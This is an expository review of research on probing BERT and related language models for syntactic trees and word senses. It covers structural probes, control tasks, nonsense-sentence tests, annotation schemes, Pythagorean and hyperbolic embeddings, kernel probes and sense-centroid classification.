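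Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) for being unlike language. A control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, and the ideal model for it is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Its selectivity was the lowest of the probes compared, which made it look like the worst probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Such conflicts arise partly because control accuracy also depends on how easily a word's identity can be read from the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Low selectivity is a good reason to doubt a score, but it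 doesn't show that the score is spurious.

### Reading off the neighbours

BERT's vector for a word does contain information about the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small network to predict a nearby word from one word's BERT-base vector, choosing from about 8,300 candidates. It predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. Its best accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. From the starting vectors, before any attention, it predicted no neighbour correctly more than about 12% of the time.

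Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe may succeed just by using the identities of nearby words. Control tasks can't rule this out, because knowing the nearby words doesn't help a probe predict random answers. Comparing BERT with an untrained network can't rule it out either, since training might only have made BERT better at storing nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that claims to have found linguistic structure in the vectors were not well founded.

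The hypothesis is hard to refute in general, because a parser also works from a sentence's words and their order. It fits the structural probe less well than the networks Kunz and Kuhlmann had in mind, because a linear map into 64 dimensions would have to turn the neighbours' identities into tree distances, which would be difficult. The layers also match poorly. Neighbours were easiest to read between layers 2 and 6 and harder above that, whereas the structural probe does best at layer 7 of BERT-base. Neither point rules the hypothesis out. The tree is linearly readable from the vectors, but it remains open whether BERT has worked out a parse or stored information from which the probe can assemble one.

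### Jabberwocky sentences

Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, yet any English speaker can parse it. A probe that detects only syntax should work as well on such sentences as on ordinary ones. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. Each pseudoword has to match the grammatical form of the original, so plural nouns keep a plural ending. "The dog near the tree barks" might become "The smope near the florb throogs". Words without a matching pseudoword are left unchanged, and each sentence keeps its original parse tree.

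Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences only, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT). They compared the probes' scores on ordinary and Jabberwocky test sentences. Two of their baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on both. "Path" links each word to the next. "Majority" looks up the sentence's length and returns a tree of the most frequent links in training sentences of that length.

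The structural probe was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. BERT's lead over Majority fell by 53%, from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on Jabberwocky. RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 dropped below the baselines, with a correlation of 0.580 against 0.584 for Path.

A second probe used the same kind of linear map but was trained to predict the links, and it was scored by UUAS. The three models' scores fell by 15.4 points on average, but all three still beat every baseline, BERT by 20.4 points.

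So BERT loses a good part of its advantage, but not all of it, on sentences without meaning. Scores on ordinary text, including Hewitt and Manning's, therefore can't be taken as measurements of syntax alone. BERT's lead was small even on ordinary sentences, where a tree chosen by sentence length scored within 0.078 of it. Undirected trees without labels are easy to guess. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. With directions and the 36 link types of Universal Dependencies, there are just over a billion.

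### Nonsense made of real words

Pseudowords are strange input for BERT too, which is another possible explanation for the drop. BERT would have to split "smope" into fragments whose vectors come from unrelated words. If BERT doesn't represent the structure of such a sentence, even a perfect probe can't recover it. The probe also wasn't trained on vectors like these, and Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the fault may lie with the probe. They would have preferred to train the probe on Jabberwocky sentences as well but didn't have enough pseudowords, and they draw no conclusion about what BERT has learned.

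Nonsensical sentences made only of real words avoid much of this problem. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) made such sentences in five languages by replacing each content word with another from the treebank that has the same part of speech, the same type of link to its head, and the same types of dependents. Further rules fix details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Two raters judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

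Arps and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. The probe recovers directed trees, so its score is the percentage of words whose head it finds correctly. Their main models were multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, ordinary text | Drop on nonsense | mGPT, ordinary text | Drop on nonsense |
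|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

English RoBERTa and GPT-2 each lost 3.6 points, much less than the 15.4 points lost in the Jabberwocky test, though the probes and model sizes differ. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found, similarly, that linear probes could still recover phrase structure, the grouping of words into nested phrases, from nonsensical sentences in the contextual models tested.

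The two kinds of nonsense remove different things. Arps and colleagues replace a verb that takes an object with another verb that takes an object, which removes plausible word combinations, such as dogs that bark. Jabberwocky also removes what BERT knows about each word's grammar, leaving only endings, word order and function words. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements by part of speech but not by grammatical surroundings, the probe's scores fell further. Knowing that "devour" needs an object is arguably part of knowing syntax. If so, the Jabberwocky test understates how much of the probe's success is syntactic, and plausible word combinations account for only a few points of its score.

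### A parser of the same size

Another possibility is that the probe's results depend on an unusual way of training it. Parsing research had long had methods for learning trees, and the structural probe used none of them. Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix B and changed only the loss. Their parser adds up the lengths of the links in the true tree, then subtracts the total length of the minimum spanning tree under the current distances:

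loss = (length of the true tree) − (length of the shortest tree)

This is zero as soon as the shortest tree is the true one. In "Dogs chase cats", setting t = 0.3 gives squared distances of 1.81, 1.81 and 2. The spanning tree is correct, so the parser has nothing left to learn. The structural probe still has a loss of 0.36, because it wants the distances to be exactly 1, 1 and 2. (This parser is also the second probe in the Jabberwocky test.)

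Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and a parser on the final layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine, but that advantage disappeared when they computed distances by counting the links between words in each method's predicted tree. The parser's correlation was then higher by an average of 0.0006.

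This result supports the claim that a linear map can recover the tree, because it shows that the structural probe had missed some of the recoverable structure. It also complicates the claim that squared distances between BERT's vectors represent tree distances. The same vectors support one map that only separates "near" from "far" and another whose squared distances approximate the whole table of tree distances. The training objective determines which map the researcher finds. The good fit to squared distances shows that BERT's vectors allow such a map, but not that it is the only or the most natural description of them.

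### Two ways to attach a preposition

The probe's score may also depend on the annotation scheme. In "The dog near the tree barked", Universal Dependencies (UD) attaches "tree" directly to "dog", while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) attaches "tree" to "near" and "near" to "dog". The schemes also differ on auxiliary verbs, so the head of "has chased" is "chased" in UD but "has" in SUD.

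Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, fitted distance and depth probes to the UD and SUD versions of the same treebanks in 13 languages. With multilingual BERT, the probes recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points with a learned average of all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. In Basque, Turkish and Finnish, the probes recovered SUD trees more accurately at some layers.

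The structural probe seems to do better on UD because it does worse on tall trees, whatever the scheme, rather than because BERT represents syntax the way UD does. Kulmizev and colleagues found that SUD trees are taller, with an average of 5.9 links from the root to the deepest word against 4.2 in UD, because function words take up extra levels. Across languages, the increase in height had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage. Basque, Turkish and Finnish express with word endings much of what other languages express with prepositions, so their UD and SUD trees have similar heights. Full parsers, which retrain BERT's weights for the task, did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%).

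The original finding doesn't depend on using the scheme whose trees are easier for the probe to recover, at least for prepositions, because the Penn Treebank trees in the 2019 studies also put "near" above "tree". But if a probe can recover two different trees from the same vectors, its success is no reason to think that either tree is BERT's own analysis of the sentence.

Even so, the probe's distances do not simply copy the scheme it was trained on. The shifts that Chen and Chin found in their three questions have no counterpart in the UD trees. The main verb might have caused those shifts, since it also differed between the questions ("see", "expect", "think"). But when they kept the main verb fixed and varied only the kind of clause after it, the words in a clause like "he ate" were still closer together than those in "him to eat" in all 13 models.

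### Sentences that mislead the probe

Average scores don't show which sentences a probe gets wrong. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the structural probe and their Polar Probe on the same treebank and models they had used in 2024. They tested both on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones built to vary one property at a time.

The distance between two words in the sentence had the largest effect on accuracy. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", placing three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Depth in the tree also mattered. For words ten links below the root in ordinary text, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw vectors.

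In a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the most deeply embedded but also adjacent, while the outermost pair, "mouse" and "moves", are at opposite ends. Depth should therefore make the inner pairs harder, and closeness should make them easier. Accuracy rose from the outermost pair to the innermost, so closeness had the larger effect.

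A probe can wrongly link a verb to the noun next to it. In sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than right ones. The problem was milder in BERT-large, whose attention runs in both directions. It was worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and worse still when the verb had the wrong ending. Hewitt's encouraging examples were therefore the easier case, because he had placed plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb.

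A word's predictability had almost no effect on the probe's success. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. When they used distance, depth and surprisal to predict the probe's successes in a statistical model, surprisal contributed little. This agrees with the small losses on nonsense made of real words. It is harder to reconcile with the Jabberwocky result, though a surprising word is still one that appeared in the model's training data.

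Both probes did far better than a baseline that links words by closeness alone, so they must be using more than word order. Yet they are least reliable where the syntax tree and word order disagree, as in "The dog near the tree barked", and such sentences would best show that a model represents a tree. The cause could be the training sentences, where most links join neighbouring words; a non-linear encoding that no linear map can capture; or the language models themselves. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on controlled sentences, which would help distinguish these causes.

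When Vigneaux and colleagues scored each type of link separately, the probe recovered a type less often the more varied its head words were, largely independently of distance. They measured variety by an entropy that counts words with similar vectors as partly the same. The same pattern appeared in the four other models they tested. The effect of variety would explain why the probe recovered indirect objects, which depend on a small set of verbs like "give", more accurately than direct objects. A fully abstract relation would be equally easy to recover whichever words it joined, so the relations in BERT's vectors are only partly abstract.

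## Why squared distance suits trees

The structural probe matches tree distance to the squared distance between vectors. Hewitt and Manning suspected that squaring worked better than using the unsquared distance because of something to do with the gradients that steer the probe's training, but they left the question open. Coenen and colleagues found a reason in the geometry of trees.

Squaring the distances matters only during fitting. Taking their square roots afterwards doesn't change their order, so the minimum spanning tree and the rank correlations stay the same.

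### Ordinary distance fails at the first branch

In "The dog near the tree barked", the word "dog" has links to "The", "near" and "barked". Each of these three words is at tree distance 1 from "dog" and 2 from the other two. No four points can have exactly these straight-line distances. If they did, going from "The" to "barked" through "dog" would cover 1 + 1 = 2, the same as going directly. A detour adds length unless the stop lies on the straight line, so "dog" would be the midpoint between "The" and "barked". By the same argument, "dog" would also be the midpoint between "The" and "near". But only one point lies directly opposite "The" at the same distance from "dog", so "near" and "barked" would be in the same place, at distance 0 instead of 2.

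The argument holds in any number of dimensions. Every tree that branches contains a node with three neighbours, so ordinary distance can reproduce only chains. "Dogs chase cats" is a chain, and its words can be placed at −1, 0 and 1 on a line.

### One perpendicular step per link

Coenen and colleagues define a power-p embedding as a placement f of the nodes as points such that, for every pair of nodes x and y,

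‖f(x) − f(y)‖ᵖ = d(x, y)

where d is the tree distance. Ordinary distance is the case p = 1. They call the case p = 2 a Pythagorean embedding, and their first theorem is that any tree with n nodes has one in n − 1 dimensions.

The proof gives each link in the tree its own axis, which takes n − 1 axes for a tree with n nodes. The root is at the origin, and every other node is one unit from its parent along the axis of the link between them. If the path from x to y has m links, it consists of m unit steps along m different axes. The difference between their positions, f(x) − f(y), therefore has m entries equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its squared length is m.

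For the four words above, with "barked" as the root, the recipe gives

barked = (0, 0, 0), dog = (1, 0, 0), The = (1, 1, 0), near = (1, 0, 1)

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| barked–dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| barked–The | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| barked–near | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| dog–The | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dog–near | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The–near | (0, −1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

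The squared lengths of the four vectors are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which are the words' depths below the root. In this ideal arrangement, a single map would serve for both distance and depth. BERT falls short of this ideal. When Chen, Fu and colleagues fitted one linear map to both targets at layer 7 of BERT-base (*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, 2021), UUAS dropped from 79.8% to 73.8% and the share of roots found from 88.0% to 83.3%.

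All Pythagorean embeddings of a tree have the same distances between nodes, so they differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The squared-distance rule therefore fixes the whole shape, with every link in the sentence's tree at right angles to every other link.

The example sentence has two determiners, "The" under "dog" and "the" under "tree". If the step from noun to determiner were the same vector both times, the squared distance between the determiners would be 2, the same as between the nouns, but their tree distance is 4. An exact embedding therefore needs a different direction for the step to each determiner. So the conflict between distance and angle in the Polar Probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues arises in any sentence that repeats a type of link, not only when two adjectives share a noun.

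### Exponents below and above 2

For any p below 2, some tree has no power-p embedding. The proof uses a star, which is a root with k children. With the root at the origin, the children are unit vectors v₁, …, v_k. Siblings are at tree distance 2, so the squared distance between their vectors must be 2^(2/p), which is more than 2 because p is below 2.

Many unit vectors can't all be that far apart. The squared length of their sum is never negative, so

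0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² = k + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the sum on the right runs over all k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different children. The average dot product is therefore at least −1/(k − 1), and at least one pair must reach this average. The squared distance for that pair is 2 − 2vᵢ·vⱼ, which is at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). As k grows, this limit sinks towards 2 and eventually falls below 2^(2/p).

With p = 1.5, two words linked to the same word must be a squared distance of about 2.52 apart. Among any five unit vectors, some pair has a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/4 = 2.5, so a tree in which a word has five links cannot be embedded. Four links are still possible, because the limit is then about 2.67.

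| Exponent p | Squared distance between siblings | Angle between their links | Most links one word can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 180° | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.52 | 105° | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.07 | 92° | 27 |
| 2 | 2 | 90° | no limit |
| 4 | 1.41 | 73° | no limit |

Few words have 28 links, so an exponent slightly below 2 might work for real sentences. In *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, Doust and Weston (2007) proved a result that implies this. In the terms used here, every finite tree also has embeddings for some range of exponents just below 2. When all links count equally, the number of nodes alone is enough to guarantee such a range. So for any cap on sentence length, some exponent below 2 works for every sentence within the cap, but 2 is the smallest exponent that works for all trees.

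Every exponent p above 2 also works, by a theorem that the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg proved in the 1930s. The relevant case, given in *Robust Estimation through Schoenberg transformations* (2011), is that raising all the squared distances among some points to a power between 0 and 1 produces squared distances among some set of points. In a Pythagorean embedding, the squared distances are the tree distances m. Raising them to the power 2/p gives the squared distances for a new set of points. The distances between these new points are m^(1/p), and their p-th powers are m.

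Such transformations can require more dimensions, as Bavaud (2010) explains in *On the Schoenberg Transformations in Data Analysis*. Trees need no extra dimensions, since n points never need more than n − 1 and the Pythagorean embedding already uses that many. But the steps are no longer perpendicular, and Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shape.

### Random steps almost work

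The exact embedding gives every link its own axis. Coenen and colleagues also describe an approximate version, the random branch embedding, which places each child at its parent's position plus a random vector. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the squared distances come out approximately right.

How approximately depends on the number of dimensions, d. Let every entry of every random vector be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which makes the expected squared length of a link 1. The spread then follows in three steps:

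1. For two nodes m links apart, the difference between their positions is a sum of m random vectors, some with a minus sign. Each of its d entries is normal with variance m/d.
2. The square of one such entry has mean m/d and variance 2(m/d)².
3. Adding up d independent squares gives a squared distance with mean m and variance d × 2(m/d)² = 2m²/d.

The standard deviation is therefore m√(2/d). Coenen and colleagues give √(m/2k) instead and don't define k. If k stands for d, their expression is too small by a factor of 2√m.

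The difference affects how well the random model suits BERT. For a tree distance of 5, the correct formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large. But the structural probe stops improving somewhere between 64 and 128 dimensions, and at 64 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.88, so a tree distance of 5 could easily be mistaken for 4 or 6. Short distances would vary less, with squared distances of 1 ± 0.18 for linked words and 2 ± 0.35 for words two links apart, so a spanning tree would seldom link the wrong words.

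To compare these models with BERT, Coenen and colleagues plotted the words of "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" in two dimensions, after applying the structural probe's map to their BERT-large vectors. Beside this plot they drew an exact Pythagorean embedding, a random branch embedding, and points placed completely at random. They saw a clear resemblance between BERT's plot and both tree models. This is weak evidence for either model, because they compared the plots by eye and Hewitt and Manning's training procedure had fitted the map to produce tree-like distances.

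### Links that are too long

An exact embedding requires every link to have a squared length of 1, but BERT's links are longer on average. Coenen and colleagues measured average squared lengths from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the type of link. Chen and Chin found something similar in newer models, where single links in their questions had an average squared length between 2 and 3.

Random variation can't explain the differences between types. Even in a random branch embedding with only 64 dimensions, the average over 100 links of one type would rarely differ from 1 by more than 0.05.

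Word order is a more serious candidate, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together in the sentence. If the probe's distances partly tracked word order, links between words far apart in the sentence should be the longest. The longest and shortest links mostly follow the opposite pattern. Links within fixed expressions like "up to" and links between passive auxiliaries and their verbs are among the longest, even though the words of a fixed expression are neighbours and a passive auxiliary is rarely far from its verb. (Vigneaux and colleagues had too little variation in distance to plot a curve for fixed expressions, and only three usable distances for passive auxiliaries.) Links to adverbial clauses are among the shortest, even though the clause's verb is often several words from the main verb.

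Word order may well explain another irregularity. Coenen and colleagues marked pairs of words that are not linked in the tree but are much closer than their tree distance implies. Prepositions were often unexpectedly close to words they relate to. Since a preposition often stands right beside such a word, a bias towards placing neighbouring words close together would produce this.

Coenen and colleagues saw a quantitative side to BERT's representation of syntax. This could be a weighted tree, in which each link has its own length w and the distance between two words is the sum of the lengths on the path between them. A Pythagorean embedding still works if each step has length √w instead of 1, so the links can differ in length and still be perpendicular.

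If the tree is weighted, the squared distance between words two links apart should equal the sum of the squared lengths of those links. Coenen and colleagues did not report checking this. The weights would also have to depend on more than the type of link, because Chen and Chin found that the distance between a verb and its subject changes with the kind of clause around them. For now, the weighted tree is the interpretation that best fits the differences between link types, mainly because the alternatives fit them badly.

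### Curved space

Hyperbolic space can also accommodate a tree's branches, without squared distances, because its volume grows exponentially with radius. Suppose three children are each at distance 5 from a root, with their links 120° apart. The children are 8.7 from one another on a flat plane but 9.7 apart on a hyperbolic plane of standard curvature, close to their distance of 10 in the tree. Hyperbolic models also need few dimensions. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a two-dimensional hyperbolic model that captured WordNet's hierarchy of nouns better than a flat model with 200 dimensions.

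Chen and colleagues built a structural probe on this idea. Their Poincaré probe maps each context embedding linearly to 64 dimensions, then moves the result into a ball whose distances stretch towards the edge. A point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 from it. Oddly, they still matched tree distance to the square of hyperbolic distance, so their experiment doesn't test whether curvature can replace squaring. They compared their scores with those that Hewitt and Manning had reported:

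| Vectors | UUAS, flat (%) | UUAS, hyperbolic (%) | Distance correlation, flat | Distance correlation, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
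| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The hyperbolic probe improved most over the flat probe on long sentences and at low rank. When Chen and colleagues brought the hyperbolic probe's curvature closer to zero, its scores approached those of the flat probe.

Chen and colleagues argue that a probe that was simply better at learning to parse would also have scored higher on the first two rows. Since it didn't, the improvement on BERT should come from BERT. But they left out Hewitt and Manning's strongest baseline, the untrained recurrent network, and another of their experiments is evidence against their argument. They inserted a small trainable recurrent network between the vectors and the probe, making the combination a parser. On ELMo's context-free vectors, this parser recovered 68.4% of links with flat distances and 74.1% with hyperbolic ones. The syntax there came from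 training on parsed sentences, so hyperbolic distance can make trees easier to fit even when the vectors contain almost no syntax. (On ELMo's first layer, the two versions performed about equally well.) Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

A test without a probe would avoid this difficulty. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal, so half the gap between them measures how far the points are from a tree. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided this quantity by the largest distance in the sample and applied the resulting measure to ten newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They report medians of about 0.995 for the middle layers of one model and 0.55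 to 0.68 for its last layer, and conclude that the middle layers are the least tree-like.

These numbers are hard to use because the triangle inequality keeps the quantity, as they define it, at or below 0.5. The test also uses unsquared distances, but in a Pythagorean embedding the squared distances equal the tree distances.

### Kernel probes

The structural probe's map is linear, and White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether BERT might store syntax in a form that a linear map can't fully reach. They kept the matrix B and replaced the distance computed from it, so that the number of parameters stayed the same. Of the three functions they tried, the best was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, with the squared distance

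2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This is 0 for identical vectors and levels off at 2 for distant ones. White and colleagues tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT:

| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
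| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS significantly in all six languages. A polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel lowered scores in all six. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They suggested that the RBF kernel succeeds because it measures closeness roughly as BERT's attention does. If all the mapped vectors had length 1, the exponential in the kernel's formula would be proportional to the exponential of a dot product, which attention normalises to get its weights. However, attention uses separate maps for queries and keys.

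The conclusion about non-linear encoding doesn't follow from the scores. For any given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear probe's distance rises, so the two distances rank all pairs of words in the same order and produce the same spanning tree. A linear map can therefore recover every tree that the RBF probe recovers.

The improvement must come from the B that training finds. Because the RBF distance levels off, it can't match large tree distances, and White and colleagues note that it makes the probe concentrate on nearby words. That would help with links but do less for the ranking of distant pairs, which got worse in three languages. The same-sized parser discussed earlier also gained accuracy from a new loss with the same kind of matrix. White and colleagues also write the linear probe's loss with unsquared distance. If they trained it that way, their baseline lacked the squaring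 that Hewitt and Manning had found helpful.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. They built their own version, which applies the non-linear function to each word's mapped vector before measuring distances, so it can in principle produce trees that a linear map can't. On the final layer of BERT-base, its UUAS was 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. On the final layer of BERT-large, the scores were 60.8% and 60.1%. These gains are small, so they give little evidence that BERT stores syntax non-linearly.

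### Does BERT have to store trees this way?

Squared flat distance, squared hyperbolic distance and the RBF distance all recover trees from the same kind of vectors, and none of the experiments shows which of them, if any, BERT itself uses. Squared distance may also have worked better for Hewitt and Manning partly because it is easier to fit. With M = BᵀB, the squared distance is (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀM(hᵢ − hⱼ), a weighted sum of the entries of M. For a square B, the loss is then a convex function of M, so it has no false minima where training could get stuck. Plain distance involves a square root, which removes this guarantee. This advantage comes from the probe and doesn't depend on what BERT's vectors look like.

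The theorem shows that squared distance is a convenient way to store a tree. A 20-word sentence needs only 19 perpendicular directions out of BERT-base's 768, and random steps can approximate the arrangement. But whether training favours this Pythagorean arrangement depends on how networks learn, which the theorem doesn't address. BERT learned by filling in blanks, a task that doesn't explicitly involve distances. A network could also record a parse in another form, such as by storing in each word's vector which word it depends on.

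## Word senses as clusters

Coenen and colleagues looked for word senses as well as syntax in BERT's vectors. They plotted the vectors, used them to classify words by sense, and then fitted a linear map modelled on the structural probe.

### Pictures of a word's uses

Coenen and colleagues' program uses sentences from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. It retrieves 1,000 sentences containing a word the user enters, runs them through BERT-base, and plots the word's context embeddings from a chosen layer in two dimensions. The plot for "die" has three well-separated clusters, for the verb, the die used in games, and the German article. The verb's cluster also has a gradient, from sentences about one person dying to sentences about many.

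The plots use UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points in the plane so that linked points are close together. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods fairly well, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. It can also break up a continuous cloud of points, especially when each point has few links, so a plot with crisp clusters could come from vectors with no gaps between them. The gradient is also a judgement by eye, since Coenen and colleagues added the labels by hand and did not report a correlation between a point's position and the number of deaths.

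Clusters don't always match dictionary senses either. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) plotted the uses of "square" and "spring", choosing the projection method that gave the more interpretable picture of each word. Town squares and the company called Square formed separate clusters, but the shape and the square number mostly overlapped. The season "spring" had a separate cluster for the spring of a particular year, as in "in spring 2005", which no dictionary would list as its own sense. The clusters seem to follow types of context, which often coincide with senses.

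### Classifying by the nearest average

To test the clusters numerically, Coenen and colleagues averaged the context embeddings of each sense in SemCor, the corpus labelled with WordNet senses. They then assigned every new use of a word to the sense with the nearest average, or sense centroid. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and "bark" occurred four times in the training data:

- tree sense: (4, 1) and (4, 3), with centroid (4, 2)
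- dog sense: (1, 4) and (3, 4), with centroid (2, 4)

A new "bark" at (3, 2) is at distance 1 from the tree centroid and about 2.2 from the dog centroid, so the classifier assigns it the tree sense. For words missing from the training data, the classifier uses the word's most frequent sense.

This classifier has no weights to fit, so it can't learn to separate senses that BERT's vectors mix together. But it separates two senses with a flat boundary halfway between their centroids, so it would work even if there were no gap between them, as in a single cloud with one sense in the left half and the other in the right. A high score therefore shows that senses occupy different regions, but not that they form separate clusters.

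The test words came from the benchmark that Raganato and colleagues standardised. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and equals the percentage correct when a system answers every question. BERT-base scored 71.1, compared with 70.1 for the same method with ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. BERT's score rose with every layer up to the last, whereas the structural probe did best in a middle layer.

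A one-point lead over ELMo is small, but Loureiro and colleagues found a larger one when they ran the same kind of test with the sum of BERT's last four layers:

| Method | Coenen and colleagues | Loureiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| ELMo | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| BERT-base | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| BERT-large | – | 73.5 |

They also tested each layer separately on another corpus. The upper layers again did better than the lower ones, but the best layers differed from those in the 2019 experiment.

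Verbs were the hardest words to disambiguate. BERT-large scored 63.2 on verbs and 75.1 on nouns, partly because WordNet divides verbs into such fine senses. "Run", for example, has 41 verb senses, 12 of them for kinds of motion. But always choosing the most frequent sense is right for only 49.6% of verbs, so BERT's vectors improved on that baseline by more for verbs (13.6 points) than for nouns (7.5).

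Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, compared each new use with individual labelled uses instead of averages. This let them look up the sentence behind every decision. They tested BERT-large, ELMo and Flair, a recurrent model that reads text character by character. On two older benchmarks with many training examples per word, BERT had a clear lead:

| Method | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
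|---|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 76.1 | 78.6 |

With SemCor as the training data and running text as the test set, BERT scored only 59.8, while the best specialised system reached 71.4. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the low score to sparse data. When a sense has only a few labelled examples, the nearest sentence may be close for reasons other than the word's sense. In one case, a sentence about guns along a river bank was closest to one about a marine taking cover behind a grass bank. Both sentences have a military setting, but WordNet lists the river bank under sloping land and the grass bank under long ridges. Many of the errors were similar confusions between closely related senses.

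### Rare senses and few examples

WordNet's sense distinctions are so fine that it is hard to tell whether an error comes from BERT's vectors or from WordNet itself. Loureiro and colleagues therefore built a test from 20 nouns, each with two to five easily distinguished senses, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. They took the sentences from Wikipedia, where the article a word links to identifies its sense.

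The nearest-centroid method with BERT-large chose the correct sense 95.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for always choosing the most common sense. But a linear classifier that used only fixed word vectors, averaged over the sentence, reached 93.8%, so BERT's accuracy here is not strong evidence for the cluster picture. For distinctions this broad, the other words in the sentence are usually enough to identify the sense, however the model processes them.

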